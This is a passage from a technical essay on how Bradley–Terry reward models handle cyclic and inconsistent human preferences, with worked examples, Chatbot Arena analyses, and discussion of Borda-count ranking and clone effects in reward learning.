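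The cyclic component can also be confined to part of the data. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Similarly, suppose a prompt has three good responses and three bad ones, each group forms a balanced 75% cycle, and every good response beats every bad one 88% of the time. The fit loses the preferences within each group, giving all three good responses one score and all three bad responses another, but it keeps the correct margin of 2 between the groups.

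### What the cyclic component costs

Xing also put a price on the part that scores leave out. The lowest average KL divergence that any set of scores can reach is approximately

(1/8) × the average squared cyclic component,

where each pair counts in proportion to its number of comparisons. This is the extra loss per label from using scores instead of predicting every pair separately. The factor of one eighth comes from the curvature of the loss. Its second derivative at a margin of zero is ¼, so missing the true log-odds by a small amount d costs about ½ × ¼ × d² = d²/8.

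On the 75% cycle, each log-odds is log 3 = 1.099, all of it cyclic. Its square is 1.207, so the approximation gives an extra loss of 0.151. The actual extra loss is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131. The table shows the same calculation for other balanced cycles.

| Majority on each pair | Lowest loss without scores | Actual cost of scores | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.688 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
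| 60% | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 75% | 0.562 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.603 |

The approximation is accurate for majorities up to about 60% and too high beyond that. It must eventually fail because the excess loss from a balanced cycle can't exceed 0.693, while the squared log-odds grow without limit. In the unbalanced example above, the approximation gives an excess loss of 0.125, and the actual value is 0.107.

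The table also shows that the excess loss falls steeply as majorities narrow. The excess loss for a cycle of 55% majorities is about a twenty-sixth of that for a cycle of 75% majorities, though in both cases all the items in the cycle receive equal scores.

### Measuring the cyclic component in Chatbot Arena

With few labels per pair, chance alone produces a cyclic component. *Who's Number 1?* (Austin, 2012) applied the decomposition to the 2010 American college football season, counting each win as 1 and each loss as −1. Three such numbers can't add up to zero, so every loop of three teams had a nonzero cycle sum, although only 122 of the 965 loops were real cycles, in which each team beat the next. By Austin's figures, the cyclic part made up 52% of the total squared preference. A single game is weak evidence of how often one team would beat another, so this percentage doesn't distinguish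 genuine cycles from luck.

Xing deals with this in chatbot votes by estimating how much cyclic component to expect from noise. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. The items being compared are therefore whole models, and each pair's log-odds combine votes on many prompts. Starting from 57,477 comparisons of 64 models, Xing dropped ties, 31% of the total, and kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 15,001 votes across 32 models and 74 pairs, which gives 43 independent loops.

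The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. To find out how much of this was noise, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores, used them to simulate the votes 2,000 times, and measured the cyclic share in each simulation. The share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% or more in only 0.8% of the simulations (p = 0.008), so scores alone are unlikely to have produced these votes.

The misfit is nevertheless only 0.0034 bits per comparison, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The one-eighth approximation gives a similar figure, 0.0038 bits, even though some log-odds in the data are as large as 1.8. Part of the measured misfit is noise, and Xing's rough correction reduces it to 0.0013 bits. This corrected figure is about the misfit of a balanced cycle in which every majority is only 52%.

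The result depends on how Xing handled ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06 on the same pairs and disappeared when pairs with fewer votes were included. When Xing dropped ties, the excess remained significant with a minimum of either 50 or 200 votes per pair. No single loop stood out, given how many there were, so the evidence comes from the total.

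Pooling votes across prompts is a more serious problem for drawing conclusions about reward models. Suppose three kinds of prompt are equally common, and voters rank the models A-B-C on the first kind, B-C-A on the second and C-A-B on the third. The pooled votes then form a majority cycle, although no single prompt has one. A reward model can fit these votes because it scores the answers to each prompt separately, but a leaderboard with one score per model can't.

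Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that voters separate closely related models more sharply than Bradley–Terry scores predict. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The difference is about 0.19 in log-odds, which is the typical cycle sum on loops through these two models and a third. No majority cycle is involved, because the larger model is ahead on both figures.

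Correcting for these relationships barely changed the leaderboard. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a correlation of 0.9999, and no two related models swapped places. Bakshi and colleagues also tested more flexible models, including one designed to represent cycles. These lowered the average loss on held-out votes by at most 0.0002, from about 1.05, and did worse than plain scores on pairs of models they hadn't been trained on. The structure Xing detected is probably real, but there is too little of it for a flexible model to learn from the votes alone.

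Bakshi and colleagues also found evidence that pooling over prompts explains some of the misfit. They had language models choose between two or three answers to the same prompt. If every answer has one fixed score, adding a third answer shouldn't change the odds between the first two. In the pooled data, the log-odds between the first two answers shifted by 0.10 when the third came from a close relative of one of the first two models instead of an unrelated model. Comparing choices within each prompt reduced the shift to 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.09. This experiment tested the effect of adding an answer rather than looking for preference cycles, but it concerns the same assumption that each item has one score.

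The closest evidence on individual responses comes from human comparisons of summaries. Pairs of summaries written by the same policy had log-odds 1.17 times as large as expected, but the effect didn't hold in the training portion of the data alone. Bakshi and colleagues consider the question unresolved for reward models.

None of these tests shows whether majority cycles exist. On a smaller set of Arena models, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that the raw vote shares didn't form a complete ranking, although one model beat each of the others. Raw shares are noisy, so this doesn't prove that voters as a whole have cyclic preferences.

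It is also hard to prove that preferences contain no cycles. The usual tests assume that there is no cycle and look for evidence against that assumption, so when they find none, there may just be too little data. The test in Toyoda (2026), *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes a violation and checks whether the data rule it out. Suppose each of three pairs has 100 labels, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C with 60% of the labels each. The test statistic is 4.03, below the 4.23 needed to rule out a violation at the 5% level. Reaching that threshold with the same 60% majorities would take about 106 labels per pair. With three labels per pair, the statistic can't exceed 4.16 even if every label agrees, although the threshold is only accurate for large samples. A typical preference dataset therefore has too few labels per pair to show that its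 annotators' majority preferences are free of cycles.

### Why cycles can be nearly certain and still cost little

Liu and colleagues seem to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion than the Arena data suggest. They proved that the probability of at least one majority cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 as n grows. They conclude that a reward model will almost surely fail to fully capture human preferences.

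The theorem assumes at least three labelers, each of whom independently draws a strict ranking of all the responses. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely, which is called impartial culture. A second version uses the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A labeler picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those left in the same way, until all the responses are ranked. The weights must stay within fixed bounds as n grows, which limits how much better one response can be than another.

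Under impartial culture, cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. Three labelers who rank three responses at random produce a majority cycle with probability 12/216, or 5.6%. If a larger set of responses is divided into separate groups of three, the rankings within each group are independent of those in the others, so each group is another chance for a cycle. The probability that at least one group contains a cycle is about 44% with 30 responses, 85% with 100, and 99.7% with 300. The probability of a cycle anywhere in the set is higher still, because cycles can also span several groups.

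A language model can produce an almost unlimited number of responses to a prompt, so a large n is realistic. The assumption about rankings is harder to defend, because real annotators tend to agree that some responses are bad, which makes cycles rarer. Zhu and colleagues calculated that five people who rank four items at random would produce a majority cycle 21.1% of the time. In HPSv2, a public dataset of human preferences between generated images, they found cycles in 6.0% of comparable cases.

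In the Luce version, the probability that a labeler ranks response i above response j is λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), where λ_i and λ_j are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores log λ_i and log λ_j. Impartial culture is the special case in which all the weights, and therefore all the scores, are equal. So in both versions, scores fit the preferences of the whole population perfectly, and every cycle sum is zero. The theorem's cycles arise because a panel of labelers is a finite sample. With enough responses, some three will be so close in score that the panel's majorities form a cycle by chance.

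Whether this is a failure depends on whose preferences matter. If the system serves only the labelers, the cycle reflects their collective preferences, and no ranking can agree with every majority preference among them. If the labelers are a sample from a larger population, the cycle is sampling error, and labels from more people would bring the fitted scores closer to the right ones.

The theorem counts a cycle of 50.1% majorities the same as a cycle of 90% majorities, so it doesn't measure the extra log loss from using scores. If 1,001 annotators rank 300 responses at random, a majority cycle is still at least 99.7% likely. But with so many annotators, the typical pair splits within about 1.6 percentage points of 50%, a log-odds of about 0.06. Even if all of that deviation were cyclic, the one-eighth approximation gives an extra loss of only 0.0005 nats (0.0007 bits) per comparison, about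 half of Xing's noise-corrected figure for the Arena. For a single balanced cycle of 90% majorities among three responses, the extra loss is 0.368 nats, more than 700 times as much.

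## What decides the order when the labels do not

Three responses whose labels form a cycle get equal scores only if the cycle is exactly balanced. One extra copy of a label is enough to put them in a strict order. In a neural reward model, labels on other prompts or the random starting weights can also order them.

### One repeated label

Suppose a dataset has the labels A over B, B over C and C over A, and the first appears twice. The total loss is

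−2 log σ(r_A − r_B) − log σ(r_B − r_C) − log σ(r_C − r_A).

The push from one label is its residual, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that label. Two copies push twice as hard. Each response wins against one of the others and loses to the other, so its score stops moving when the upward and downward pushes are equal. That happens for all three responses when

2(1 − σ(r_A − r_B)) = 1 − σ(r_B − r_C) = 1 − σ(r_C − r_A).

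The last two terms are equal only if r_B − r_C = r_C − r_A, so C's score lies halfway between the other two. If m is the margin of A over B, the other two margins are both −m/2, and the condition becomes

2(1 − σ(m)) = σ(m/2).

Substituting u = e^(m/2) turns this into u³ − u − 2 = 0, whose only real solution is u ≈ 1.521, so the margin is 2 log 1.521 ≈ 0.84. If A scores 0, C scores −0.42 and B scores −0.84.

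These scores agree with the repeated label but contradict the other two, B over C and C over A. They therefore agree with only two of the four labels, while the order A, B, C would agree with three. The fit minimizes average loss, not the number of contradicted labels. Its average loss is 0.642, while the lowest possible with B level with C or above it is 0.651.

The same calculation works for other numbers of copies. The table sets A's score to 0 throughout.

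| Copies of A over B, B over C, C over A | B | C | Order | Labelled pairs satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | all equal | none |
| 101, 100, 100 | −0.013 | −0.007 | A, C, B | 1 of 3 |
| 2, 1, 1 | −0.84 | −0.42 | A, C, B | 1 of 3 |
| 10, 1, 1 | −2.48 | −1.24 | A, C, B | 1 of 3 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1.06 | 0.53 | B, C, A | 2 of 3 |

One extra label among 301 is enough to determine the order, although the margins are then tiny. When one label has more copies than the other two, the fitted order contradicts those two, but when it has fewer, the order contradicts only that label.

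The labels don't have to be unanimous. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 75% prefer C to A, and the dataset compares A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the order is again A, C, B, with margins about half as large. The majority is the same size for all three pairs, so the responses' scores differ only because one pair is compared more often.

Leaving out a pair has a bigger effect. If the dataset never compares C with A, the fit matches the other two majorities exactly and gives the order A, B, C, with A 2.20 above C. It then predicts that 90% of annotators prefer A to C, when 75% prefer C to A. With the same annotators, leaving out A against B instead gives the order B, C, A, and leaving out B against C gives C, A, B.

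This effect of frequency follows from the weighting theorem by Pukdee and colleagues. Their experiment on preferences that scores can't express doesn't demonstrate it, because they designed the experiment to keep the best-fitting scores fixed. In datasets with one pair per prompt, frequency can still matter across similar prompts. If a dataset has many prompts with a short and a detailed answer, and few with a detailed and a friendly one, the short-versus-detailed comparisons get more weight.

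### Features that won on other prompts

Other prompts can break a tie through the weights that all prompts share. Suppose the score is a weight θ times the length of the response in hundreds of words, and that A, B and C have 300, 200 and 100 words. When the scores are equal, each label in a balanced cycle pushes θ in proportion to the difference in length between its winner and its loser. These differences are 1, 1 and −2, which add up to zero, so the cycle exerts no net push on θ. The same is true of any other feature, because the differences around a cycle always add up to zero.

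Labels from other prompts can therefore set the weight θ with little interference from the cycle. Suppose there are 100 such labels, each comparing two responses that differ by 100 words, and the longer response wins 70 of them. θ then settles at 0.80, compared with 0.85 without the cycle, and the model ranks A, B and C from longest to shortest with margins of 0.80 between neighbours. If the shorter response had won 70 times instead, the same cycle would have produced the reverse order with the same margins.

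Once the scores separate, the cycle slightly counteracts the separation, which is why θ drops from 0.85 to 0.80. With enough training, a network that can recognise the three responses individually could bring their scores back together, but it is unlikely to do so in brief training.

Another experiment by Pukdee and colleagues shows how much other prompts matter in real text. They trained a linear layer on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from one of four public datasets, and tested every version on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Accuracy averaged 74.0% after training on HH-RLHF, 74.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF, 78.4% on SHP (a collection of Reddit comparisons) and 82.2% on UltraFeedback itself. The reward models trained on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback must have ordered at least 8% of the test pairs differently, although both used the same features. Standard errors across five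 random seeds were 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, so the choice of training data affected overall accuracy far more than the seed did.

That experiment doesn't identify the features responsible. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, point to length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy. In their illustration, most of the chosen responses in the training data agree with the user, so the reward model learns to reward agreement and ranks the responses wrongly when the better one disagrees. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry loss meant to reduce the scores' dependence on such features, and report higher accuracy on test data where the features no longer predict the label. This is good evidence that ordinary reward models rely on shortcuts.

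Neither experiment tested cycles or evenly split pairs separately, so the claim that shortcuts decide the order there is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Wu's flip experiment also showed that labels on some pairs change the margins on others. When a pair's own labels cancel out, they do little to counteract that influence.

### Starting weights and regularisation

Two reward models can fit the training data equally well and still disagree about a contested pair. Suppose both models score a response by a weighted sum of its length and politeness. On every other prompt, the chosen response is 2 units longer and 1 unit more polite than the rejected one. On the contested pair, A is 1 unit longer but B is 1.5 units more polite.

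Labels on the other prompts push the length and politeness weights in the ratio 2 to 1. If plain gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, it passes through weights of 1.0 for length and 0.5 for politeness. These give a margin of 2.5 on every training pair, and A beats B by 1.0 − 0.75 = 0.25. If the weights start at −0.1 and 0.2 instead, the same updates give 0.9 and 0.7. The margin on the training pairs is still 2.5, but now B beats A by 0.15. The training labels can't correct the starting difference because it has no effect on any pair they cover. Adding one label each way on the contested pair would pull the margin between A and B toward zero but never reverse their order.

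A penalty on large weights gradually removes that starting difference, and in this example it ranks A higher. However, it also favours features that the network represents on a larger scale. If the network recorded length in units twice as large, the training pairs would differ by 1 in both features, and the smallest weights that fit them would be equal. B would then win by 1.25, although neither the responses nor the labels had changed. A penalty on the scores themselves shrinks the margins but leaves a balanced cycle tied. It doesn't remove the starting difference or favour features on a larger scale.

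Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much reward models trained on the same data differ. They trained Google's small language model Gemma-2B-it with a single output layer on about 50,000 preference pairs. Then they froze the network, added nine more output layers and trained all ten together for half a pass over the data. On the preferred responses in RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores ranged from about 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2 points.

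Adding a constant to every score leaves the margins between responses unchanged, so differences in the scores alone would prove little. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also checked the margins between preferred and rejected responses, which varied substantially too. They attribute the variation to limited data and randomness in training. But all ten layers shared the same frozen network and processed the same records at the same time, so the differences must come almost entirely from the starting weights, apart from the first layer's earlier training. With 2,060 steps and a learning rate of 0.00001, the optimiser could move each weight by only about 0.02, roughly the size of a typical starting weight in such a layer.

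The experiment by Banerjee and colleagues shows that starting weights change margins on real text. It is weaker evidence about order, because they don't report how often the ten layers produced different winners, or whether this happened more often on contested pairs. The artificial experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closer to addressing that question, since results varied more between runs as the share of ambiguous pairs increased.

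Seeds also matter for language models trained on conflicting material. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three base models in five ways on texts that mixed political viewpoints, with three seeds each. The typical spread between seeds in a score for agreement with Democratic positions ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training. These models write answers, so the result only suggests what might happen in a reward model.

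### The order of the training data

If a reward model sees each label only once, the order of the labels can matter. For example, the scores of A, B and C might start at zero, and the model might train with steps of size 1 on A over B, then B over C, then C over A.

The first label moves A to 0.5 and B to −0.5. The second label ranks B above C, but B's score is now lower than C's, so the update is larger, at 0.62. B rises to 0.12 and C falls to −0.62. The third label ranks C above A, but C's score is now well below A's, so the update is 0.75. The final scores are 0.13 for C, 0.12 for B and −0.25 for A.

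The model's scores agree with the last label in training and contradict the other two, although B and C are nearly tied. If training begins with B over C and ends with A over B, A comes first and B last. Each later label changes the scores more because the earlier ones have moved them against it.

Steps a tenth as large shrink the gap between the top and bottom scores to about a hundredth of its size. Repeated passes with shrinking steps would remove the gap, since the best-fitting scores are equal. Reward models often train for only one or two passes, so some of it could remain. None of the experiments above varied the data order alone, so its influence on contested pairs in real reward models is an inference from the arithmetic.

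### Training on nothing but cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of cycles in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. They built four datasets from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which a language model rated several responses to each prompt for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that formed a loop when each comparison used a different criterion. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness, and C beat A on helpfulness. They then recorded the three comparisons as ordinary preference labels, without the criteria.

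The four datasets each had between 216 and 363 instances. Both numbers are multiples of three, so an instance may be one labelled pair from a loop of three, which would mean between 72 and 121 loops per dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma-2B-it for 50 passes, one record at a time. They compared the Bradley–Terry version with their own pairwise model, which gives each response a vector instead of a single score.

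The pairwise model reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy results don't support their conclusion that any Bradley–Terry model "behaves like a random guess" on cyclic preferences. Three responses have six possible strict orders. If the labels prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each satisfy two of the three labels, and the other three orders satisfy one. A scalar reward model can therefore get at most 66.7% of the pairs right and, unless it gives tied scores, at least 33.3%. Picking an order at random would get 50% right on average.

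Three of the four Bradley–Terry results are close to the maximum possible accuracy. If the test covered all three pairs in every loop and no scores were tied, we can also use the accuracy to work out how many loops had two pairs right.

| Criteria used in the loop | Bradley–Terry accuracy | Loops with two of three pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 87% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 85% |
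| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 50% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 89% |

Luck doesn't explain the three high figures. With 72 independent loops, random orders would typically score within about two percentage points of 50%, and closer with more loops. "Random guess" better describes the probabilities that the best Bradley–Terry fit assigns, since the fit gives every pair in a balanced cycle a probability of 50%.

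Accuracy near the ceiling more likely arises because training covered some pairs in each loop less often than others. The fit then satisfies the two better-covered pairs and contradicts the label on the third, as in the 1, 2, 2 row of the earlier table. A perfectly balanced cycle doesn't explain this accuracy, because its best-fitting scores are equal and whatever breaks the tie could just as easily satisfy one pair as two.

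The description of the test is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues say that they tested on the training dataset "but with different comparison pairs". They can't simply have trained on two pairs from each loop and tested on the third, because a scalar model that learned the first two would get the third wrong, and its accuracy would be near zero. A mixture of pairs seems more likely, but we can't be sure without the scores or the margins.

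The test also provides little evidence about how the pairwise model handles new prompts. Its 100% accuracy after 50 passes over a few hundred instances shows that it can store these loops, but it may not recognise a cyclic preference that wasn't in its training data.

### A cycle below a clear winner

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, tested a more realistic arrangement, also built from UltraFeedback. Three responses to each prompt form a loop as before, and a fourth beats all of them on the selected criteria. Each prompt therefore has six labelled pairs, three within the loop and three that include the fourth response.

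Huang and colleagues trained both the pairwise model from Zhang and colleagues and their own model, which adds an ordinary score to the pairwise part, on this data. Accuracy rose from about 50% to about 75%, plateaued, and then rose toward 100%. A model that had learned to put the winner first but had learned nothing about the loop would be expected to plateau at 75%, because it would get all three of the winner's pairs right and half of the other three on average, or 4.5 out of 6.

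A scalar reward model could complete the first stage too. If it ranks the winner first, it gets the winner's three pairs right, plus one or two of the three in the loop, so its accuracy on a prompt is 4/6 or 5/6. The maximum is 83.3%, and the average is 75% if the order within the loop is random. The plateau therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned no order within the loop or an arbitrary one.

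Huang and colleagues report no scalar baseline for this dataset, so their experiment doesn't test the mathematical ceiling. A baseline would have been useful because the Bradley–Terry fit should keep the correct winner while tying the other three responses. Their results show that a model that can represent a cycle doesn't always learn it. The smallest pairwise model, with two numbers per response, failed to learn the cycle in this setting. The model with the added score reached 75% accuracy sooner than a pairwise model with four numbers per response, and finished with higher accuracy.

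### Cycles made by changing the question

In both experiments, every loop comes from switching criteria between comparisons. This can happen even when each criterion ranks the responses consistently. Suppose three unrelated criteria each put A, B and C in a definite order. The chance that A beats B on the first, B beats C on the second and C beats A on the third is one in eight, and the reverse loop is equally likely, so a quarter of all triples would form a loop.

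Such loops are a fair test of what a model can represent. They also imitate what human annotators might do if they judge one pair mainly on honesty and the next mainly on helpfulness. But an annotator who always weights the criteria the same way and adds them up gives each response an overall score, and those scores can't produce a loop. Ratings combined after the fact don't show whether people change their weights from pair to pair often enough to create majority cycles.

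Zhang and colleagues give two examples from UltraFeedback that they say are cyclic without any change of criteria. In one, the prompt asks for the history of an arts centre in Mississippi, and the three responses have these ratings:

| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.50 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.25 |
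| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.25 |

The averages rank C above A above B. Counting how many of the four criteria each one wins doesn't produce a loop either. C beats B on three, C beats A on two with one loss and one tie, and A and B win two each. To get a loop, Zhang and colleagues suggest that A beats B for accuracy, that "some evaluators" prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and that others prefer C to A because C is more thorough. Both the reason and the evaluator change from one comparison to the next.

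The other example, about a school cooking competition, has the same problem. The suggested loop requires A to beat B, but B has the higher rating on three of the four criteria. No evaluator compared the responses in either example, so the examples only illustrate how a cycle could arise.

The source of the ratings also limits the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues describe their accuracy measure as the share of human preferences predicted correctly, but a language model produced the UltraFeedback ratings. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) avoided combining separate ratings by looking for cycles in direct comparisons of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 responses. But its judges were Llama 3 models, so it also measures the consistency of AI judges.

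Liu and colleagues, in their paper on Skywork-Reward-V2, give a rough indication of where cycles occur in data used to train real reward models. Their internal analysis classed about three-quarters of the pairs as objective and a similar share as uncontroversial. Cycles and conflicting labels were concentrated in the remaining quarter, where the tasks were more subjective. They also say that cycles typically appear across similar prompts and responses, which is consistent with how few prompts have enough pairs to form a cycle on their own. They give no count of cycles, and their labels come from both people and AI systems, so the analysis suggests where to look for cycles in human labels but not how many there are.

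## When majorities agree but the learned ranking is wrong

Even when the majority preferences contain no cycle, so that one ranking agrees with all of them, the Bradley–Terry fit may return a different ranking.

Suppose 55 of 100 annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and all 100 annotators prefer B to C. The majorities therefore give the order A, B, C, which is also how more than half the annotators rank the responses. But if the dataset compares the three pairs equally often, the fit scores B highest, 0.53 above A, and scores A 0.99 above C.

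| Pair | Observed share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are off by 18 points. The unanimous labels raise B's score far above C's. The labels comparing A with C are nearly even, so A's score stays fairly close to C's, and B ends up above both. More labels wouldn't help, because the observed shares here are already exact.

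### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a theorem that explains this result. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count if the dataset compares every pair equally often, labels are unlimited, and each response can take any score. A penalty on the squared scores doesn't change this ranking. A response's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the other responses. A's is 0.55, B's is (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725, and C's is 0.225, so B ranks first.

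The proof starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to one response's score. For A, it is proportional to the predicted shares for A minus the observed ones, added up over A's opponents. At the best fit the derivative is zero, so

σ(r_A − r_B) + σ(r_A − r_C) = P(A beats B) + P(A beats C).

In the example, 0.37 + 0.73 on the left equals 0.55 + 0.55 on the right. Now add one half to both sides, as if A were also compared with itself. Since σ(0) is one half, the left side becomes f(r_A), where

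f(t) = σ(t − r_A) + σ(t − r_B) + σ(t − r_C).

The same steps for B and C give f(r_B) and f(r_C), with the same function f. Because f always increases with t, the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this short version of the proof and traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

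The fit therefore matches each response's average result, not its result in any one pair. B's results against C affect its rank as much as its results against A. If a share p of annotators ranks the responses A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, then A's Borda count is p and B's is 1 − p/2. A comes first only if p is above two-thirds.

The fit can't rank a majority winner last, though. The responses' Borda counts average one half, and a response that wins all its majorities has a count above one half, so at least one other response must rank below it.

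The theorem also assumes unrestricted scores. A real reward model computes scores from features, so it can rank two responses in the opposite order to unanimous labels. Suppose the score is a weight times the response's length, and every annotator prefers a 200-word response to a 300-word one, and both of these to a 100-word one. The longer response wins two of the three comparisons, including the one with the largest difference in length, so the fitted weight is positive. The 300-word response then ranks first, although everyone prefers the 200-word one. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such failures occur for linear reward models under a broad family of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss. With unrestricted scores and equally frequent pairs, this failure can't happen if each annotator's preferences are consistent. If everyone prefers A to B, then A also beats any third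 response at least as often as B does, so A has the higher Borda count.

### When some pairs appear more often

Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for a broader case, in which the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution and some responses may come up more often than others. The fit then ranks responses by their chance of beating a random draw from that distribution. The proof still works because a common response appears proportionally more often against every opponent, so its frequency cancels out of its equation.

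The proof fails for other patterns of comparison, because each response then faces its own mix of opponents and no single function f applies to all of them. In the 55–45 example, A and B get equal scores if the dataset compares B with C exactly one-eighth as often as it compares each of the other two pairs. If B–C comparisons are rarer than that, A ranks first, matching the majority preferences, even though B still has the higher Borda count.

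A response's win rate doesn't determine its learned rank either. When B and C are compared one-sixth as often as each of the other pairs, A wins 55% of its comparisons and B wins 53%. The fitted model still ranks B first because most of B's comparisons are against A, while half of A's are against the weaker C.

### Adding a response can change the winner

If the dataset contained only A and B, the fit would put A ahead by log(55/45) = 0.20. Adding C puts B ahead of A by 0.53, even though no annotator has changed their mind about A and B and none prefers C to B.

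Near-copies of a response have a similar effect. Suppose the comparison set contains several versions of B, which annotators choose between at random. Each version still beats C every time and A 45% of the time, but it beats the other versions only half the time, which lowers its Borda count. A and B tie at 0.55 when there are eight versions of B, and A comes first when there are nine or more.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, constructed a population in which adding a single copy of one alternative changes which alternative ranks first. A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. The Borda counts are 0.55 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.46 for C. Adding an exact copy of C gives A another opponent it usually loses to and B another it usually beats, so A's count falls to 0.51 and B's rises to 0.55. The majorities form a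 cycle, so neither A nor B is clearly the right winner, but the copy adds no information about anyone's preferences.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested this with text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave the highest average score to descriptions that mentioned romance, but one trained on a version with added near-copies gave it to descriptions that mentioned art. The study used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

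Halpern and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the set. Adding a near-copy then mostly splits the original's weight between the two responses instead of increasing their combined weight. In the Paris experiment, the weighted fit gave nearly the same scores with and without the copies. They point out that someone still has to choose how to measure closeness and what counts as the whole space, and both choices affect the weights.

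Even with duplicates removed, the ranking would still depend on which responses are compared. In RLHF, those responses are whatever the chosen language models happened to write. NVIDIA used 17 models for HelpSteer3, and a different selection could give different Borda counts with the same annotators.

### Differences that annotators miss

Reversals can also occur when all annotators want the same thing. Xing considers three responses with true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The true reward is the value an annotator would assign after considering everything relevant. The observed log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number, so the majority favours the better response in every pair.

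When the log-odds are small and the pairs equally frequent, the fit is close to the score part of the decomposition described earlier, which adds up each response's log-odds and divides by three:

- A: (ε + ε)/3 = 2ε/3
- B: (−ε + 5ε)/3 = 4ε/3
- C: (−ε − 5ε)/3 = −2ε

Adding 2ε to each score sets C to 0 and gives 8ε/3 for A and 10ε/3 for B. The fit ranks B above A, although A is better and most labels on that pair favor A.

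The reversal can also occur when preferences aren't tiny. With ε = 0.4, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and the exact fit puts B about 0.12 above A. The correct order returns once ε exceeds about 0.63, which corresponds to 65% majorities for A, because B's share against C is by then close to 100% and can't grow much further, while A's shares still can.

Xing's proposed explanation is that annotators have limited attention and notice some differences more easily than others. In this model, the log-odds for a pair are

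η + β × (difference in true reward).

The multiplier β measures how much of the difference annotators notice, and η covers any tendency unrelated to quality, such as a habit of choosing the first response. If β were the same for every pair and η were zero, all the log-odds would scale by the same factor and the fit would keep the right order. In the example, η is zero but β is ε for A and B, ε/2 for A and C, and 5ε for B and C. Annotators are ten times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C. This could happen if B and C were almost identical except for one obvious mistake in C, while A took a different approach that was harder to check.

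An even split can then mean that the responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that annotators rarely notice. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the pair a small reward margin in both cases. Collecting more labels of the same kind is inefficient, because halving β roughly quadruples the number needed to tell which response is better.

To check whether sensitivity varies, Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the right answer each time. For each one-unit difference in accuracy, the log-odds of choosing the closer bar rose by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and 2.70 for the most sensitive. People also took longer on harder choices, averaging 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences, so recording response times might help identify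 missed differences. The experiment supports the view that β varies between people, but judging angles is very different from judging text, and the experiment doesn't show that β varies enough between pairs of responses to reverse a reward model's ranking.

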